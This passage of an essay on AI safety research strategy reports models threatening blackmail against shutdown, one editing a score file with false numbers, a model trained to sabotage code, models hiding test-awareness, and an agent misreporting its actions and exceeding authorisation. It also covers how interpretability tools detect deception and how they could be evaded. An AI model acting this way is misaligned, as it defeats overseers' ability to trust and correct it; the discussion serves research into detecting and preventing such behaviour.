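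The model also uses these representations. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed all the strongest patterns of this kind, it could still write fluently and recall facts, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. This is one of the better reasons to expect the method to work on more dangerous models. A dangerous plan would usually take several steps, and if models can reason this way only with representations that people can read, a model couldn't easily plan in secret. Nobody knows whether the same will be true of much more capable models or of looped ones.

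Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives three examples from safety testing. In one, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models sometimes responded with blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with tests, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This agrees with the 2025 audit, but here too the intervention itself may have caused the behaviour.

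In another example, from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false numbers. In the same audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked their findings with other methods.

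The third example is a model that researchers trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests where the model's code looked unremarkable, the lens showed "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately" as the model began to answer. The lens showed nothing similar in an unmodified model.

These are striking results on large models, and two of the three concern systems that people used. But they are selected cases, and an auditor would also need to know how often the lens shows "fraud" during harmless work, such as writing a crime novel. A list with no suspicious words wouldn't prove that the model was behaving well either, because the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

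Well-practised skills can bypass the representations that the lens reads. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those representations while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it continued the passage in perfect Spanish. Sabotage that training had made equally automatic might not appear in the lens, although it did in the planted saboteur.

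Training can also change what the lens picks up. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" then began to appear in the lens, and the model behaved better even when nobody interrupted it. But Amodei's worry about training a model against its own detector applies here too, since a careless developer might change the words in the lens without improving the model's behaviour.

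### Segerie's objections, three years on

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) made the best-known case that none of this would work. Segerie no longer regarded interpretability as a priority, and he says he deliberately overstated his claims so that people would argue with them. Friends who defended the field found his arguments too general, so he went through its proposed uses one at a time.

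He was most confident in rejecting the plan of listing every concept in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. A component that responds to guns might belong to a model that would try to shoot people or to one that can merely recognise a gun. Danger depends on how the parts work together, just as whether a substance is poisonous depends on how its atoms are arranged. This objection has held up well. Researchers have not produced a complete list for any large model, and the labels on sparse autoencoder components have often turned out to be wrong. The newer tools don't need a complete list, though. It is harmless for a model to have a concept of fraud, but it is a bad sign when that concept appears during a routine coding request.

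Segerie also argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He expected that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would have done so with ordinary prompting. The shutdown study fits this prediction. So does much of what happened with Sonnet 4.5, where the first sign of trouble was that the model kept writing that it was being tested. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators also worked out what had happened largely by reading the agents' reasoning.

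But he went further and doubted that steering adds much to what prompting can do. The audit is evidence against this. Testers could tell a model that a situation is real, but a suspicious model has no reason to believe them, and Google DeepMind thinks it very hard to write test situations realistic enough to fool future models. Steering let the researchers suppress the suspicion directly. Prompting also depends on what models reveal in their writing, and they seem to be revealing less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from fully understanding networks to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic had found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

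Segerie also objected that interpretability was nowhere near good enough to detect deception. He used an eight-level scale by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, on which only the top two levels would help against deceptive models, and thought the field had reached level two. Nanda had already suggested that finding signs of deception was much easier than auditing a model completely. Later results support Nanda in cases where the model isn't resisting. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 understood very little of how it worked but still learned something about it that ordinary tests had missed.

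Hubinger's scale, however, is about whether tools would withstand a model trying to deceive them, and the evidence since 2023 barely addresses that. It also doesn't settle a point that Segerie borrowed from him. A model that would seize power if it got the chance need not be thinking about power while it answers customers' questions, just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A detector would then have nothing to find until the chance came. The planted saboteur showed the word "secretly" even on routine requests, but its developers had trained it to sabotage code, so it may have had sabotage in mind far more often than a model that is merely willing to commit it.

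A better test would start with a model that had learned to misbehave without anyone intending it and had passed the usual tests. Investigators would have to find the problem by examining the model's internals, then confirm it from its behaviour. The edited score file in the Opus 4.6 audit comes close, because nobody had trained the model to cheat, but anyone who checked the file could have seen the cheating.

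## Whether the work would happen anyway, and whether it speeds up AI

Even if today's tools turn out to work on dangerous models, a researcher who helps build them might achieve little, because somebody else would have built them without her. She might even do harm, if the tools bring dangerous AI closer. Both worries arise from the near-term usefulness that makes dual-benefit work attractive, since companies pay for useful research and it helps them sell AI.

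### What a researcher adds

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists some signs that a problem is neglected: solving it brings companies no quick profit, most researchers lack the skills for it, it concerns rare disasters or the far future, or people don't think it respectable.

They also rate a dozen research problems from one to three. Transparency, which covers most of interpretability, gets three for importance but only one for both neglectedness and tractability. Honest AI, which includes detecting when a model's output contradicts what it represents internally, gets three for neglectedness. These are two people's judgements from 2022, and companies have put a lot more resources into interpretability since then.

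Here is an example with invented numbers. A dual-benefit project is worth 10, and there is an 80% chance that others would do it in time. The researcher makes a difference only in the other 20% of cases, so on average she adds 2. A project that helps only in the long term is worth 5, but the chance of others doing it in time is just 10%, so she adds 4.5. In general, she adds

(1 − p)V

where V is the project's value and p is the chance that others would do it in time. The dual-benefit project is worth twice as much, yet she does more than twice as much good by choosing the other. The two choices are equal when 10(1 − p) = 4.5, which means p = 55%. So she doesn't need a precise estimate, only a view on whether p is above or below 55%.

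Now suppose the dual-benefit project also does harm of 2 by speeding up AI. If others did the project instead, they would do the same harm, so she has to discount it in the same way:

0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6

The harm reduces what she adds by only 0.4. The more likely others are to do the work, the less its effect on the speed of AI counts against her doing it, so a critic who says that companies will do all this research anyway can't also blame her for the full acceleration.

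Whether the work would happen anyway depends largely on how narrowly a researcher defines her project. A company will probably pay for a probe that catches most misuse of its product, but it has much less reason to pay for research on whether the probe would still work on a model that was trying to evade it. A researcher can therefore choose a neglected problem within a crowded field, though she then gives up some of the near-term benefit.

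### Removing obstacles to deployment

Amodei hoped that interpretability would let banks use models they now avoid. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could see this as a reason not to invest in interpretability. Removing a large obstacle to using AI makes it more valuable to industry and governments, which then invest more in it, and dangerous AI may arrive before anyone is ready.

Partly successful research might make a system reliable enough for a company to deploy but not enough to be safe, and many such systems together could contribute to a catastrophe that none would cause alone. Research on AI explanations seems especially prone to this risk, since Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can lead people to follow an AI's mistakes.

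More valuable AI could also set off a race in which companies or governments neglect safety to get ahead. Armed forces also adopt technology from industry, so a method that stops a delivery robot from misidentifying people could help make an autonomous weapon practical, even if the method's inventor never works for a government.

Keeping the research secret wouldn't solve these problems and might make them worse. The company that owned it could still deploy sooner, and its rivals would still spend more to catch up, but they would have to do so without the safety method.

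None of this shows how much such work speeds up AI. Helping a bank explain its mortgage decisions probably does much less to hasten dangerous AI than helping a leading company train its next model, although both remove obstacles.

### Testing for spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure capability spillover by recording how much a method improves both a safety metric and general capabilities, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A good method improves safety more than ordinary progress would have.

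One way to write this is

ΔS − kΔC

where ΔS is the gain in safety, ΔC is the gain in capability, and k is how much safety usually improves with each unit of capability. Suppose that among existing models, each extra point of accuracy goes with 1.5 extra points on a test of anomaly detection. A new method raises accuracy by 4 points and anomaly detection by 10. Ordinary progress would have brought 6 of those 10 points, so the method deserves credit for 4. (These numbers are also invented.) Hendrycks and Mazeika show that, for image classifiers, researchers can improve anomaly detection with little gain in accuracy.

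Some researchers object that they have to advance capabilities to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require this. They add that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway, and safety researchers can use the results when they come.

However, the test only measures what a model can do, while many obstacles to deployment concern whether a company is willing to use it. Goodfire's probe for personal data doesn't make Rakuten's AI agent any better at its job, so it would easily pass the test, but it could still help Rakuten use such agents more widely.

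### Learning from human feedback

The best-known safety method to have become part of a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

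σ(r(A) − r(B))

with σ turning the difference into a probability, as it does in a probe. The developers then train the original model to give answers that score highly.

Christiano began writing about this approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge a model's actions and train it on those judgements. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and a treacherous model could act too quickly for anyone to correct it. But most researchers he talked to thought even the simple version was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked and then move on to its deeper problems. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people in the first project. By the time Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, some of his team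 had begun applying the method to products. ChatGPT, which was trained this way, came out in late 2022.

Hendrycks and Mazeika used human feedback as an example of spillover. People prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences across many tasks can amount to making it more capable.

Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the method mattered little to companies' profits at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As the method became more profitable, he argued, companies also became more certain to develop it without him. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

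Christiano also thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes would be more painful and people would oppose them more. The delay might also be temporary, because if AI seemed less capable than it was, people would invest less for a while and then catch up abruptly when they noticed. He expected most of the effective safety work to come when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he preferred steadier progress towards that point.

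Christiano's main critic in the comments argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed more of ChatGPT's impact to its free and convenient chat interface, and to people not having noticed how good the underlying models already were.

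There was some evidence about how much the method itself mattered. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with the full human-feedback method, and Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest improvement. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which seemed to have been built without the method and behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. The Bing example is weak evidence because it depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

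The disagreement shrank once they compared figures. The critic was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, so even the highest guess was less than four months. The critic thought the $10 billion would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn new companies into the race.

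Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

His point about timing also complicates the earlier calculation. Suppose that others would finish the dual-benefit project in time for dangerous AI, but two years later than the researcher. She then adds nothing to long-term safety, yet companies can deploy AI two years sooner. If that does harm of 0.5, she adds on average

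0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2

instead of 1.6. Once p is above about 94%, she does more harm than good. (People who use the technology also benefit sooner, which would offset some of this.) So if others are certain to do the work, the harm from acceleration disappears only when they would do it at about the same time.

Being early has to bring some benefit to make up for this. Christiano hoped it would let researchers start sooner on harder problems. But he conceded that most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and began to work only on later models. He had expected some of them to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed human feedback. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

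### Whether interpretability has improved models

Interpretability has had no commercial success comparable to ChatGPT, but some of its findings may have helped people design better models. Potts asserts that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, such as H3 and BASED.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared earlier and the model reads "Mrs" again, the head looks back to what followed last time and makes "Dalloway" more likely. State space models, an alternative to the usual transformer design, carry forward a compact summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. This saves computation on long texts but makes exact recall harder.

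The claim holds for H3. Its designers used small artificial tasks, one of them modelled on induction heads, to find out what earlier state space models couldn't do, and then designed H3 to do it. So a discovery about the internals of transformers gave engineers a target for a different kind of model. It is hard to say how large this spillover was, because engineers who compared transformers with state space models would probably have noticed the trouble with recall anyway, and induction heads supplied a test rather than the new design.

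Potts also cites research on how models represent the position of words, which he says led to methods that helped models handle very long texts. He counts this as interpretability only in a broad sense, so it is weaker evidence about the kind of work that safety researchers fund. He advises the field to produce more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety". Doing so might well win over sceptical colleagues, but a researcher who fears speeding up AI could hardly follow this advice.

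### Which safety problems improve with capability

Some safety problems may go away as models improve, whether or not safety researchers work on them. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to find out which.

They gave 26 chat models a capabilities score based on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives some of the results, with all safety scores arranged so that higher is safer.

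| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

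For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow general capabilities. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

Even the choice of formula can matter. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. One measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a language benchmark, and the other, called RMS calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20. The reason is that

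Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + refinement

and the refinement term shrinks as a model gets more answers right. A more accurate model can thus get a better Brier score without being any better at knowing when it is wrong.

These correlations are better evidence about neglectedness than about spillover. They suggest that developers will reduce misconceptions simply by making better models, but not that a method for reducing misconceptions makes a model more capable. Researchers would have to test that by applying the method to one model and measuring its effects on both misconceptions and capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

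Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow, which they can identify by looking for safety scores that fall as general capability rises. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also helps people who want to do harm. But persistent problems aren't always neglected. Flattery tended to get worse as models improved, yet OpenAI quickly fixed it in GPT-4o once users noticed.

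Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and backdoors because these had no well-established benchmarks. Their results therefore don't show whether interpretability problems will be solved without dedicated work.

Later studies support the general warning but complicate the details. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation with capability was negative. One popular bias test, often the only one that companies report for a new model, behaved more like a test of reasoning. By contrast, models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended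 to refuse too many harmless ones, so general ability couldn't explain both scores.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents, including one in which models judge whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Overall accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested just nine models. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are a larger sample, but a small change in their correlations shouldn't persuade anyone to switch careers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also finds that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than growth in general ability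 would predict.

### The release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse on two safety evaluations. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

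OpenAI wants a model that stays within its limits but still pushes through obstacles, which Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described as a trade-off, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The new model had become less likely to stop before completing a task, the article reports. A more persistent agent is more useful, but it may also continue when it should ask permission.

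Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that OpenAI is trying to find the cause and hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model. Fixing the fault would therefore also remove OpenAI's stated reason for holding back a more capable model. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test might well miss this, because the fix could leave the model's scores on capability benchmarks unchanged.

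Researchers may still have good reason to work on such faults, because a model that stays within its limits is safer than one that doesn't, and a less careful company might release the unsafe kind. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to fix the fault itself, so p, in terms of the earlier example, is probably close to 100%. An outside researcher would therefore add little to the safety of the product, and would speed up its release only if she found the answer sooner. She might add more by working out how to tell whether a fix made the model honest or only taught it to do well in the tests.

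### When AI does the fixing

Other people might do the work anyway, and now AI systems might too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied AI systems that carry out alignment research. The systems worked on ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, they had to propose training methods and data that would reduce it while largely preserving the model's general capability.

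The best methods significantly reduced the faults they targeted. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark that the automated researchers hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the automated researchers ideas from people to start with didn't improve the results, which suggests that they may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem.

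If this holds up, current faults that people can measure will become much less neglected. In the earlier example, if automated researchers raised the chance that somebody else does the dual-benefit project from 80% to 95%, the human researcher would add 0.5 instead of 2, before counting any harm. The chance that somebody else does the long-term project might stay low for a while, because nobody has a good benchmark for a model that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Chen and colleagues used broader checks than a single benchmark, but they too judged models by their behaviour.

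That advantage could disappear as soon as somebody builds such a benchmark, since automated researchers could then start on the long-term problem too. Building it may be one of the more valuable things left for a person to do. It would also be easy to build one that measures the wrong thing, as happened with the bias test that turned out to measure reasoning.
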